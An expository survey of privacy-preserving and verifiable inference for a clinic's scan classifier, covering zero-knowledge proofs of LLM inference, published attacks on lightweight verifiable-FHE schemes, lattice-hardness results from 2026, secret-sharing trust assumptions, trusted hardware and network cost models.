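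A zero-knowledge proof adds random masks so that the client learns only that the answer is correct. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues use such proofs to let a provider show that it ran the promised language model without revealing the model's parameters.

Zero-knowledge proofs do not hide the scan from the server, however. They hide the prover's secrets from the verifier, and here the server is the prover and the clinic is the verifier. To make an ordinary proof, the server needs every intermediate value in the network, which it can compute only from the unencrypted scan. A clinic that wants both privacy and a proof has to combine the proof with FHE or secret sharing.

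The client does not have to be online while the server makes the proof. The server can use a technique by Fiat and Shamir to compute each random number by hashing everything it has sent so far. It can't tailor a polynomial to the random number, because changing the polynomial changes the hash and therefore the number. However, it can privately try as many false polynomials as it likes until one passes, so the soundness error has to be much smaller than in a live exchange.

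To prove ReLU or softmax, modern systems use tables of permitted inputs and outputs. The server shows that every pair it used is in the table. Suppose for simplicity that the table contains only the single numbers 0, 1 and 2, and that the server used 1, 1 and 2. It declares how often it used each entry, and a proof technique called LogUp checks at a random X that

$$\frac{1}{X-1} + \frac{1}{X-1} + \frac{1}{X-2} = \frac{0}{X} + \frac{2}{X-1} + \frac{1}{X-2}.$$

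If the server had used a 3, the left side would contain 1/(X − 3), which nothing on the right can match. But p copies of 1/(X − 3) add up to zero modulo p, so a server could use a false entry p times without detection. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system where p is about two billion and a proof for 16,384 tokens involves 700 billion lookups. The system splits the lookups into groups of at most about one billion and checks each group separately.

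### Proof costs in 2025 and 2026

zkLLM, a system from 2024, takes 803 seconds to prove one pass of Llama 2 13B. *DiFR* repeats an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would therefore take 18 days to prove, plus 23 days for commitments. This estimate is much too high. The server has to commit to the weights only once, and the 803 seconds cover a pass through 2,048 tokens.

In February 2026, Pal, Zahran and colleagues considered zero-knowledge proofs infeasible for large models (*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*). Two systems from November 2026 show that this has changed.

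Sable proves that Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, produced a given text from a given prompt. The proof covers every token of the reply, the decision to stop, and the random choice of tokens. Proving 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU and costs about 6.4 cents at public rental prices. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. The soundness error of the interactive proof is about 2^(−103).

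Anthropic's FlashProve handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion per token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests using such proofs to detect when a routing service has secretly substituted another model or an attacker has tampered with the text. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times ordinary inference. By default, a proof checks only one generated token. Another option checks every token of a stored reply, but uses a looser test of whether the model would have chosen each one.

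The table combines figures from Solberg and from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), which compares the resources that proof systems use. The hardware and the proven statements differ, so the times per token show only the general trend.

| System | Model | Hardware | Seconds per token | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2 13B | one A100 GPU | 0.39 | under 200 kB | yes |
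| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | processor without GPU | about 0.68 | not given | yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | one RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 0.023 | 141 MB | no |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick | one H100 GPU | 0.009 | 18.8 MB | yes |

Xia and colleagues also list Attestable, whose vendor reports 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters on one H100. An H100 can hardly generate text faster than that with a model this size, even without a proof, so the figure probably leaves out much of the proving time, or the proof covers only part of the computation.

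Sable's proofs are too large to attach to every reply, and checking one takes 19 seconds on a single processor core. They also leak information about the model's weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights completely. Sable therefore suits open models, while FlashProve also suits proprietary ones.

Both systems prove the output of an integer version of the model, because floating-point results vary with the order in which a GPU adds numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has 8.3% higher perplexity than the original, and its most likely next token differs from the original's at 13.7% of positions. FlashProve's version differs from its original at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. A clinic would have to test the integer version's accuracy, because the original's published accuracy would not apply.

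Xia and colleagues describe several reasons why proving is still slow compared with inference. GPUs are fastest with 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but proof systems use numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The server also has to commit to every intermediate value. For a 16,384-token text, Sable commits to about 600 billion numbers, roughly 18 times the number of parameters in the model.

Servers can divide this work. In *NanoZK* (2026), the server first runs the network and uses hashes to fix the values passed between layers. Separate machines can then prove the layers at the same time. The client can check the proofs for a 12-layer network in about 22 milliseconds.

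The server can also reduce the work by proving only some of the layers. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) takes this approach with models from GPT-2 to Llama 2 70B. The server commits to the whole computation and then proves a random sample of layers. If the sample contains 8 of 80 layers, a server that falsifies one layer escapes detection 90% of the time. The server must not be able to influence the sample, or it could keep making new commitments until the sample excludes the false layer.

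### Following a random path

In March 2026, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, proposed checking an even smaller part of the network. The server commits to its trace, which is the list of all the values the neurons produced. The client then follows one random path backwards:

1. It picks a random output neuron. The server reveals that neuron's value, the values of all the neurons that feed into it, and the weights on those connections.
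2. The client checks these numbers against the commitments and recomputes the neuron's value.
3. It picks one of the neurons that feed into this one and repeats the check, until it reaches the input.

Anchuri and colleagues ran their protocol and zkLLM with Llama 2 7B on the same computer, but took zkLLM's proof size from its original paper.

| | zkLLM | Random path |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make the proof | 388 s | 5.8 ms |
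| Time to check it | 2.36 s | 12.4 ms |
| Proof size | 183 kB | 3.4 MB |
| Weights revealed to the client | none | those along the path |

The protocol is more than 60,000 times faster because the server does little more than hash numbers it has already computed. The tradeoff is a much weaker guarantee, which Anchuri and colleagues call other-model soundness. The protocol mainly detects a server that has run a noticeably different model, whereas a standard succinct proof exposes any false step with near certainty.

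The claim that checking paths can reveal a different model rests on experiments rather than on a cryptographic assumption. If two models give clearly different outputs, their internal values should differ in many places too, so most paths should reveal the difference. The experiments compared two image classifiers trained on different animals, and Llama 2 7B with its chat version. All the paths tested showed measurable differences, although these were small in the early layers. The client has to tolerate small rounding differences between computers, so it needs a threshold that separates rounding differences from differences between models.

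Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge traces by gradient descent, the method used to train networks. None of about 3.5 million paths through the forged traces of Llama 2 came close to passing. A server can cheat more simply by changing the value of one neuron. For example, a classifier might compute its score for a bleed from 512 neurons, one of which has a weight of −0.5. If the server reports 100 instead of 0 for that neuron, the score falls by 50. The server can compute every later step correctly from the false value, so only the check of that neuron fails, and a random path includes that neuron with probability 1/512.

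Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which is 1/N for a layer with N neurons, and suggest checking several paths. To catch the altered neuron 95% of the time, the client would need about 1,530 paths, which would go through 95% of the neurons in that layer. Checking that many would save the client little or no work compared with recomputing the layer.

They also write that for networks with only two possible answers, like the clinic's, the guarantee extends to any kind of cheating, because the server can only flip the answer. This does not seem to follow, because the server can also choose the trace, and changing one neuron can be enough to flip the answer. The protocol is more useful against a provider that routinely runs a cheaper model, since an auditor can send many requests and penalise the provider if any fails.

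Anchuri and colleagues describe a stronger variant with two servers, at least one of which must be honest. If the servers return different answers, the client searches their traces for the step where they diverge and checks only that step. The number of steps in the search grows logarithmically with the model's size. As in their main protocol, the servers need to see the input.

### Why proofs about ciphertexts take so much work

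With FHE, a server can compute without seeing the scan. To show that the answer is also correct, the server can prove that it carried out the agreed operations on the ciphertexts. This combination is called verifiable FHE. *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* (Cheon and Jang, 2025) describes this approach as highly inefficient with current proof systems, particularly because of relinearisation and bootstrapping.

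Even a simple multiplication involves far more numbers under encryption. In Fan and colleagues' CKKS set-up, a fresh ciphertext holds 32,768 values. The server stores it as two polynomials with 65,536 coefficients each, and stores each coefficient as about 37 smaller remainders. That makes 4.8 million numbers, so multiplying every value by a known weight takes about 150 multiplications per value instead of one, and the proof has to cover all of them.

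Rescaling adds divisions, which are harder to prove than multiplications. Suppose the server divides 56 by 10 and rounds down. It can show that 56 = 5 × 10 + 6, but 56 = 2 × 10 + 36 is also true, so it must also prove that the remainder lies between 0 and 9. An unencrypted network needs one such proof for each value it rounds, while rescaling a CKKS ciphertext requires them for millions of remainders. Relinearisation and rotation need similar proofs, because the server splits the ciphertext into small pieces before multiplying them by the evaluation key, and it must prove that the pieces are small.

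Bootstrapping has no counterpart in the unencrypted network. To show that it refreshed the ciphertext without changing the message, the server has to prove that it computed every rotation and multiplication in bootstrapping correctly.

Fan and colleagues needed 366 seconds for one encrypted pass of 128 tokens. If proving that computation took 41 to 50 times as long as running it, as in Sable, the proof would take roughly four to five hours. This estimate is probably too low, because Sable's speed depends on fitting every value of the network below a 31-bit prime, while the CKKS moduli have about 59 bits each.

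### Test values hidden in the ciphertext

Several groups have tried to avoid such proofs by hiding a test in the encrypted data. Pal and colleagues argue more generally that methods for private inference can also make verification efficient, and the planted inputs of mix-and-check use the same principle. But hidden tests have a weakness under FHE, because the server can compute on them too.

In *vFHE*, Lou, Santriaji and colleagues (2023) hide a checksum, which they call a blind hash, that works much like Freivalds' test. Suppose the client's data are the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and its secret multipliers are again 1 and 3. The client encrypts both rows and adds their weighted sum, (10, 14), as an encrypted third row. The server multiplies all three rows by its matrix. The client then decrypts the result and checks that the third row still equals the first plus three times the second.

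In their test, the checksum increased the server's time from 2,078 to 2,124 milliseconds, about 2%. But the basic check shows only that the server treated all three rows alike. If the server multiplies by a matrix of zeros, it returns three rows of zeros, and the client accepts them because 0 + 3 × 0 = 0. Any other wrong matrix would also pass. A client that knows the weights can prevent this by multiplying (10, 14) by the correct matrix itself, which is Freivalds' test.

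The checksum also stops matching the values after a nonlinear layer. For example, the values 2 and 5 have the checksum 2 + 3 × 5 = 17. Squaring them gives 4 and 25, whose checksum is 4 + 3 × 25 = 79, but the server would square the old checksum and get 289.

VERITAS, which Chatel and colleagues presented in 2024, was designed for whole computations with exact integers. One of its two methods, replication encoding, fills half of a ciphertext's slots with test values whose results the client knows, and the other half with copies of the real input. With four slots, the client might encrypt (4, 7, 7, 9), where 7 is the real input and the positions are secret. If the function is squaring, an honest server returns (16, 49, 49, 81). The client checks that the test results are 16 and 81 and that the other two results agree.

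Cheon and Jang found an attack on this method that always succeeds:

1. The server rotates the ciphertext and compares the slots with one another under encryption. Only the copies have equal values, so it gets an encryption of (0, 1, 1, 0). It can't read this, but it can compute with it.
2. It computes the correct results and multiplies them by an encryption of (1, 0, 0, 1), which leaves (16, 0, 0, 81).
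3. It computes any false result it likes, say 50, multiplies it by the encryption of (0, 1, 1, 0), and adds the two ciphertexts.

The client decrypts (16, 50, 50, 81). Both tests are correct and both copies agree, so it accepts 50.

The other method in VERITAS, polynomial encoding, hides the real input and a test on a line in a new variable Y. The real input is the value at Y = 0, and the test is the value at a secret point α. The server computes with the whole polynomial, and the client checks the result at α. Cheon and Jang's attack does not require the server to know α. If F is the correct result, G is a false one and t is a prime modulus, the server returns

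$$H(Y) = G(Y) + (F(Y) - G(Y)) \cdot Y^{t-1}.$$

The last factor is 0 at Y = 0, so the client gets the false result. Y^(t−1) is 1 modulo t at every other point by Fermat's little theorem, so the test passes for any nonzero α. This attack also succeeds every time if the server can do enough multiplications. It can in VERITAS, because the client helps to keep the polynomial short.

Cheon and Jang also attacked a scheme that Albrecht and colleagues designed in 2024, which works just like mix-and-check but evaluates a cryptographic function rather than a neural network. In the suggested configuration, the client hides 10 tests among 11 copies of each of 105 inputs. To cheat, the server evaluates a function that outputs 1 for about one input in 32 and 0 for the rest, and adds the output to the corresponding input. All copies of an input change in the same way, so they still agree. The attack succeeds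 if the server alters none of the 10 tests, which has a probability of 73%, and at least one of the 105 inputs, which has a probability of 96%. The overall probability of success is therefore 70.2%, although the scheme was supposed to have 80-bit security.

If the clinic uses FHE, the same idea greatly weakens mix-and-check. With 22 copies of one scan and 22 tests, the server was supposed to have a one-in-two-trillion chance of cheating undetected. If it applies a function that alters about one distinct input in 23, its chance of altering the scan but none of the tests is about 1.6%. If it can compare the inputs under encryption, it can find the copies every time. Secret sharing among several servers gives more protection because a corrupt server cannot compare two shared values without help, and an honest server would not take part in the extra steps.

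### Attempts to repair the lightweight schemes

More tests would help Albrecht and colleagues' scheme, whose encryption parameters severely limit what the server can compute. Reducing this attack's success rate to 2^(−80) would take about 1,750 tests instead of 10, and more if the server could evaluate a more selective function.

For replication encoding, the client could withhold the key for rotating by one slot, so that the server can't compare neighbouring slots. But the server needs the same key for bootstrapping. Cheon and Jang therefore examined a variant with several secret keys, which allows bootstrapping but prevents comparisons. They broke this version too, by applying a random selection function to each slot. With n slots, the attack succeeds with a probability greater than

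$$\frac{1}{e\,(1 + n/2)},$$

or about 1% for 64 slots. Changing other parameters doesn't help. The repair might deter a company that fears exposure, since most attempts fail, but it does not come near one in a trillion.

| Method | Added work | What a malicious server can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Succinct proof of all ciphertext operations | far more than the encrypted computation itself | refuse to answer |
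| Blind hash | about 2% in one matrix product | use a different matrix |
| Replication encoding | half the slots hold tests | forge any result |
| Replication encoding with several keys | further keys | forge a result with a chance of roughly 1/n |
| Polynomial encoding | grows with every multiplication unless the client helps | forge any result |

A client that wants protection against any malicious FHE server therefore still needs a full proof, despite its enormous overhead. The lightweight methods could catch hardware faults and programming errors, because these don't change in response to the test.

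### Homomorphic secret sharing with verifiable evaluation

In homomorphic secret sharing, the client gives each server a share of its input. Each server evaluates the function on its share without communicating with the others, and the client combines the results. Additive sharing already does this for linear layers with public weights. More elaborate schemes support some nonlinear functions, but they normally assume semi-honest servers.

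*Homomorphic Secret Sharing with Verifiable Evaluation* (Choudhuri, Goel et al., 2025) adds a short proof that anyone can check. The client can rely on an accepted answer even if every server is malicious. The authentication codes in SPDZ give a weaker guarantee, because colluding servers can forge the tags. Privacy still requires at least one honest server, because the servers could learn the client's data by pooling all their shares.

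Choudhuri and colleagues give a general method for adding verification to existing semi-honest schemes, rather than a scheme for one particular kind of function. The method requires that the existing scheme produce errors with only negligible probability, but it does not depend on how that scheme works internally.

The functions a client can verify therefore depend on the underlying scheme. Many practical two-server schemes support branching programs, a class that includes short formulas and simple decision procedures. In the usual versions, each multiplication must involve one of the client's original inputs, so the servers can't directly multiply two intermediate results. This restriction makes them poorly suited to deep neural networks, because even a squared activation multiplies an intermediate result by itself. Other schemes support general circuits, but they use techniques similar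 to FHE and have much of its overhead.

The construction is theoretical, and nobody seems to have run a neural network with it yet, so its running time on the clinic's classifier is unknown. However, the servers would avoid the thousands of message rounds that interactive secret-sharing protocols can need.

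## What each method assumes: separate servers, hard lattice problems, sealed hardware

Homomorphic secret sharing keeps the clinic's scan private only if at least one server is honest. Every other way of hiding the scan also depends on some assumption.

| Method | Assumption | Who could break it | Would the clinic notice? | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret sharing | Too few operators pool their shares | The operators, a common owner, a government, a hacker | No | Every scan whose shares still exist, and any check that relies on the servers staying apart |
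| FHE | Nobody can solve Ring-LWE at the chosen size | Anyone with a much better algorithm and a machine to run it | Only if someone publishes the attack | Every scan encrypted under the key, including old copies |
| Sealed hardware | Nobody can read or alter what happens inside the chip | The chip's maker, or anyone who can touch the machine | Probably not | The scan and the correctness of the answer |

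### Who runs the servers

Secret sharing assumes that the server operators do not collude. If two operators hold the clinic's 7 as the shares 62 and 46, one can email its share to the other, who recovers the 7 by adding the two modulo 101. The clinic would not notice from the answers, which would arrive as usual.

The separation between two operators can fail even if neither intends any harm. If one buys the other, the same managers control both sets of shares. If both are in the same country, its government could order them to hand over their shares and forbid them to tell anyone. Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI* mentions the group's legal challenge to secret notices that the British government uses to undermine encryption.

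Hackers are a threat mainly when the operators have something in common. Suppose each operator has a 2% chance per year of a serious break-in. If the break-ins are independent, the chance that both operators suffer one in the same year is 0.04%, or once in 2,500 years. But if a tenth of the break-ins exploit a flaw in software that both use, the chance is at least 0.2%, or once in 500 years. Two companies are much less separate if they run the same program on machines rented from the same cloud provider.

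The best-known deployed systems compute totals or prices, not neural networks. In 2008, Danish farmers traded contracts for growing sugar beet in an auction that used secret sharing to hide their bids, which would have shown how profitable their farms were. Danisco, which bought the beets, owned one server, the growers' association owned another, and the research project that built the system owned the third. Any two of them could have reconstructed the bids together. The growers' association had good reason not to help Danisco, since the two negotiated prices, but the farmers still had to trust the researchers not to help it.

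An Estonian study in the 2010s linked students' tax and education records on three servers. Two state agencies each ran one server, and Cybernetica, which developed the software, ran the third. This arrangement protects the records from a curious employee at one agency, but it seems much weaker against the government itself.

During the Covid pandemic, phones with Apple and Google's exposure notifications could split their usage statistics between the National Cancer Institute and the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), a non-profit. Mozilla later chose ISRG to run one of the two servers for some of Firefox's statistics and runs the other itself, so users have to accept Mozilla's choice of partner.

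The advantage of such arrangements is that secretly reading the data takes at least two organisations, each with its own staff, lawyers and liabilities, so one stolen password is not enough. But collusion leaves no trace, so the absence of known collusion is only weak evidence that none has happened. Trusting the operators seems most reasonable when they have opposing interests, answer to different governments and run different software, and least reasonable when one pays the other and could replace it.

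The operators can limit the damage by deleting their shares after each answer, so that a later merger or break-in doesn't expose old data. If they must keep the shares, they can refresh them. For example, server 1 adds 30 to its 62 and server 2 subtracts 30 from its 46, which leaves 92 and 16. These still add up to 7 modulo 101, but a thief who took the old 62 last year and takes the new 16 today gets 78 instead of 7. Both precautions require at least one operator to delete its old shares, which the clinic can't verify either.

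### The lattice problem behind an FHE key

With FHE the clinic doesn't have to trust a second operator, but its one server holds the encrypted scans and the public key, which are all an attacker needs to try to decrypt the scans. In CKKS, the public key is a pair of polynomials, a and b, where a is random and b = −a·s + e, with s the secret key and e a small random error. Anyone who can find s from a and b can read every scan encrypted under that key. BGV and BFV, two FHE schemes for exact integers, have public keys of nearly the same form.

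A small example with single numbers modulo 101 shows the attacker's task. Suppose the public numbers are 30 and 59, and the attacker knows that 59 = 30s + e for some small s and e. If s is 1, e must be 29. If s is 3, e must be −31. If s is 2, e is only −1, so the key is probably 2. The possible pairs (s, e) form a regular grid, called a shifted lattice, and the attacker is looking for an unusually short pair. This is easy with one unknown but hard with thousands, because the time the best practical methods take grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, for a fixed modulus and noise level.

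Ring-LWE is a version of the general problem, Learning With Errors (LWE), in which the unknowns are the coefficients of a polynomial and a single random polynomial *a* supplies all the equations. In Fan and colleagues' set-up, *a* has 65,536 coefficients (the ring degree). Ordinary LWE of the same size would use a square table of 4.3 billion independent random numbers.

This regularity may help an attacker too. A quantum algorithm can break Craig Gentry's original FHE system of 2009, which used structured lattices. In 2016, cryptographers found a classical attack on FHE schemes based on NTRU, another structured lattice problem. FHE needs a very large modulus, which let the attack break parameters that people had believed secure. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (Gao, Han and Hu, 2026) reports that HAWK, a lattice signature scheme, left the standardisation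 process of the US standards body NIST in July 2026 after an attack by Straznickas and Weis.

*Beyond LWE* (2026) reviews a theoretical argument for the hardness of Ring-LWE. Anyone who could solve random Ring-LWE problems could, with a quantum computer, also find fairly short vectors in every ideal lattice, a highly structured kind of lattice. Ring-LWE is therefore hard if the worst cases of the ideal-lattice problem are hard, but attacks on structured lattices cast doubt on that assumption.

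CKKS needs one more assumption, which has nothing to do with better algorithms. The clinic must not show the server its decrypted results at full precision. In the toy example, the client decrypted the list (507, 363, 503) and the sum 711 to 701. A server that learns the 701 can subtract it from 711, and it then knows exactly that

$$507 s_1 + 363 s_2 + 503 s_3 = 10 \pmod{1000}.$$

The noise is gone, so three such equations would generally let an attacker solve for the three-number key. In the polynomial version, one full-precision result can be enough. Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio described this attack in 2021. The usual remedy is to round the result or add fresh noise before sharing it.

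### The quantum algorithm of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for structured lattices that an internal version of its model Claude had found. It applies to lattices built from polynomials with the same rule as in CKKS, X^n = −1, where n is a power of two. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, saw the results two weeks earlier. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, apart from smaller factors, as

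$$n^{\text{poly}(k)\,\log n},$$

where n is the ring degree and k is the rank, roughly the number of polynomials that make up the secret. For a fixed rank, this grows far more slowly than an exponential. If we ignore all constants, n^(log₂ n) is 2^64 for a degree of 256 and 2^256 for a degree of 65,536. The exponent is only four times as large, although the degree is 256 times as large.

But the constants matter a great deal. CIRG estimated that using this attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's structured-lattice standards for exchanging keys and signing messages, would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, even at the lowest security levels. Older attacks on the standards need much less computation. Anthropic reported no improvement in classical attacks on mainstream lattice systems, and none in quantum attacks on unstructured lattices.

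Most of this reassurance concerns the standards, and FHE differs from them in ways that matter here. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the degree at 256 and raise security by increasing the rank, whereas FHE designers increase the degree. Gao and colleagues treat a CKKS public key as a problem of rank one, the lowest possible.

| | Ring degree | Rank of the secret | Size of the modulus |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | 256 | 2 | 12 bits |
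| CKKS for Llama 3 8B | 65,536 | 1 | about 2,200 bits |

Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, points out that the attack needs extremely large ring degrees, while the standards use only 256, 512 or 1,024. Ryan adds that the modulus, error size and rank also strongly affect whether an attack works. An estimate for FHE would have to include all of these.

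CIRG gives no figure for FHE, and nobody seems to have published one as of early December 2026. The attack is probably impractical against FHE too, because its exponent still grows with the degree, though the lower rank makes the attack easier. But the high degree doesn't give FHE a large safety margin, because designers use it to make up for the security lost to the huge modulus, and they usually aim for parameters at which the best known attack takes about 2^128 steps. An improved quantum attack could therefore break FHE before it breaks the standards.

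Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concludes that Ring-LWE no longer counts as hard for quantum computers, but sees no imminent danger to current encryption because the attack needs a quantum computer, its constants are huge, and systems that use these lattice problems usually combine them with another method. Only the first two reasons apply to FHE. A browser can combine ML-KEM with an older key exchange so that an attacker has to break both. The clinic can encrypt its ciphertext a second time for the trip to the server, but the server has to remove that layer before it can compute.

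Switching to unstructured lattices would also be harder for FHE. Aaronson expects post-quantum cryptography to make this switch and use larger keys, but CKKS would also lose its slots, which depend on polynomials. One compromise would be to use many smaller polynomials, as ML-KEM does, since the attack slows down as the rank grows. This would make FHE slower, and it is not a complete defence, because *Beyond LWE* describes a conversion by Albrecht and Deo that turns higher-rank problems into Ring-LWE with a larger modulus and more noise.

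The evidence for unstructured lattices looks better. CIRG writes that some of Anthropic's other findings strengthen the theoretical foundation of these lattices. A related quantum algorithm, in *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026), also doesn't yield an attack on standard LWE, because it needs more specially prepared quantum states than the known method of converting LWE into such states can produce.

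### Slightly faster classical attacks

The clinic might worry more about attacks that run on ordinary computers. Several appeared in autumn 2026. All are subexponential, meaning the exponent in their running time grows a little more slowly than the number of unknowns.

Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, covers unstructured LWE with small errors. Gao and colleagues extended the approach to structured lattices and to the public keys of BGV, BFV and CKKS. Their attack works with just one of the small primes that make up the large modulus, and its running time is about

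$$2^{N/(2D)},$$

where N is the ring degree and D grows extremely slowly. With a degree of 65,536, 59-bit primes and a typical amount of noise, D comes to about 2.8. If we ignore lower-order terms, the attack would take around 2^11,800 steps, which is far worse than existing attacks. For the NIST schemes, Gao and colleagues themselves write that their results do not establish any loss of concrete security.

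Another group of attacks followed the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-part conditions can be true. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the hypothesis with faster algorithms. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) explains that the improvement is slight and that a weaker hypothesis allowing for it remains plausible. *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (2026) considers the new algorithms unlikely to be practical.

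Finding a Ring-LWE key can be written as a large logical problem of this kind. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, a derivation written by ChatGPT with prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart, gives a running time of

$$2^{O\left(M/\sqrt{\log M}\right)},$$

where M is the number of ring equations used, times the degree, times the number of bits kept of each coefficient. With one equation, a degree of 65,536 and eight bits, M is about 524,000. If the hidden constant is 1, the exponent is more than 100,000. The derivation starts with keys made of zeros and ones, and trying every such key would take only 2^65,536 steps. At this size, the attack would therefore be slower than guessing.

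These attacks do not threaten today's keys, but they weaken the theoretical case for relying on FHE over long periods. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that stress-testing strengthens cryptography. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells software for computing on encrypted data, and so has an interest in the matter. The argument is a good one for future systems, but stress-testing does not help with a scan that the clinic encrypted years earlier.

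### What secret shares still owe to cryptography

In secret sharing, a single share made with truly random numbers is secure against unlimited computing power. In 1988, Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson proved that a whole computation can be equally secure, provided that a majority of the servers are honest and their links are private. Two servers on their own cannot achieve this for general functions, and most practical systems give up this security in some step to save time or traffic.

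The network links are the most obvious weak point. The clinic sends 62 to one server and 46 to the other, and someone who records both transmissions and later breaks their encryption can add the two shares to recover the input. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that ML-KEM now protects about 70% of browser traffic reaching Cloudflare's network, usually paired with an older algorithm. That algorithm is normally based on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* (kjfriedo) reports that researchers in Bochum also published a subexponential classical attack on elliptic curves after the hypothesis fell. A practical attack on structured lattices could therefore expose recorded shares as well as FHE ciphertexts.

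The clinic can avoid this problem for its input, because the first server's share is random and does not depend on the scan. The clinic could fill a one-terabyte disk with random numbers, enough for nearly half a million slices, and deliver it to the first server by hand. Later it would send only the second server's share over the network, and that share is useless to an eavesdropper on its own. The answer and the messages between the servers would need similar protection.

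Short seeds are another common compromise. Instead of sending server 1 two megabytes of random numbers for each slice, the client can send a 16-byte seed that they both expand with a pseudorandom generator. Server 2 holds the scan minus the expanded numbers. With unlimited computing power, server 2 could recover the scan without colluding with anyone, by trying all 2^128 seeds until one turned its share into a picture of a head. No known computer could do this, and a 32-byte seed would leave a much larger margin against quantum computers.

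Preparing Beaver triples is the most serious exception. In the earlier multiplication, the servers opened x − a = 88, where x was 7 and a was 20. Anyone who learns a can add it to 88 and get 108, which is 7 modulo 101. SPDZ prepares its triples with lattice-based homomorphic encryption, so a server that keeps the offline-phase messages and later breaks the encryption can recover the hidden numbers. Systems that use oblivious transfer or garbled circuits similarly depend on public-key encryption or ciphers. A trusted dealer removes the need for such encryption, but the dealer knows every a and must never see the opened differences.

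These details matter for a head CT, which can identify the patient for life. Martin reports that officials already worry about someone collecting encrypted data now and decrypting it a decade later. An FHE server needs the ciphertext to compute on it, so it can keep a copy. The clinic can switch to stronger parameters for new scans but can't re-encrypt a copy the server kept.

With secret sharing, the clinic's scan can become more secure over time. Suppose two servers use true randomness, triples from a dealer and links that nobody can decrypt. Once one server and the dealer have deleted their data, no later discovery in mathematics can recover the scan. This is a strong argument for secret sharing when data must stay secret for decades, if the clinic believes that the operators are separate today and delete what they hold.

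### Sealed hardware

A third option lets the server see the scan, but only inside a sealed area of its processor that the operator cannot read. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell such chips. The processor encrypts what it stores in memory and uses a built-in key to sign a statement of which program it is running. The clinic checks this signed statement, called an attestation, before it sends the scan. The clinic has to trust the chip's maker, the chip's design and the secrecy of the built-in key.

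In 2025, several university teams attacked such systems with inexpensive devices placed between the processor and its memory. Some of the attacks relied on the processor always encrypting the same data at the same address in the same way, which lets an observer recognise repeated values. With enough observations, researchers extracted attestation keys. An operator with such a key can run an ordinary program outside the sealed area, read the scan, return any answer it likes and sign a statement that everything happened inside. The clinic cannot detect this because the signature is valid.

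The chip makers generally replied that their products are not designed to withstand attackers with physical access. That may satisfy a company worried about remote hackers or other customers of the same cloud, but it is a poor answer for the clinic, which distrusts the owner of the building that houses the machine. Slalom's checks depend on the same assumption.

Sealed hardware is more convincing as an addition to secret sharing. If each operator runs its server inside a sealed area, ideally on chips from different makers, an employee who wants to pool the shares must first extract them from two chips. The seals would also make it harder for a hacker to use one software flaw against both operators. Two operators with physical access to the chips could still collude if they were determined to.

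## Comparing costs: computation, traffic, delay and accuracy

Published running times for private inference range from milliseconds to hours. Much of this spread comes from the network, the hardware and what the researchers chose to time. For a protocol whose steps do not overlap, the running time is roughly

$$T = C + R \cdot d + \frac{B}{w},$$

where C is the computation time, R the number of rounds, d the network delay per round, B the amount of data sent and w the bandwidth.

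Take a hypothetical protocol that needs 500 rounds and sends 10 GB. Leaving out computation, it takes this long on three connections:

| Connection | Delay per round | Bandwidth | Waiting | Sending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same building | 0.2 ms | 10 Gbit/s | 0.1 s | 8 s | 8.1 s |
| Long distance, fast line | 70 ms | 10 Gbit/s | 35 s | 8 s | 43 s |
| Long distance, ordinary line | 70 ms | 100 Mbit/s | 35 s | 800 s | 835 s |

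Halving the number of rounds would save 17.5 seconds in each long-distance case. That is 41% of the total time on the fast line but only 2% on the ordinary one, where the designers should reduce traffic instead.

The formula also explains why large savings in traffic often bring much smaller savings in time. Zhang and colleagues used packed shares to cut online traffic by a factor of up to 11.2, but the online phase became at most 2.6 times faster. If both figures came from the same run, sending data would have taken about two thirds of the original online time, and packing would have left the remaining third unchanged.

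When the clinic outsources the work, the 10 GB travel between the servers. Data centres usually have fast lines, so the middle row is the most realistic for two separate operators. Operators under different governments are less likely to collude and expose the scan, but they also tend to be far apart, which adds delay to every round.

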